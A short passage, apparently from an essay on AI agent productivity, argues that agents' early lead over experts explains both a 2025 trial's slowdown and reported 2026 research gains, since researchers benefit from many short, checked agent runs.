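Agents' early lead over experts is compatible with all of these figures. At the time of the 2025 trial, agents had this lead on benchmarks, but the workplace multiplier was below 1 because developers who knew their code well spent more time supervising the AI than it saved them. At Anthropic in 2026, researchers report large gains although agents still can't make the most important contributions to training a model on their own. A researcher can use the early lead repeatedly by giving an agent small tasks, checking each result and stepping in before the agent gets stuck. The crossover budget limits how long it is worth leaving an agent alone, but not how much a researcher gains from many short runs. That gain depends on how quickly the researcher can think of the next task and tell whether the last one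 went well.
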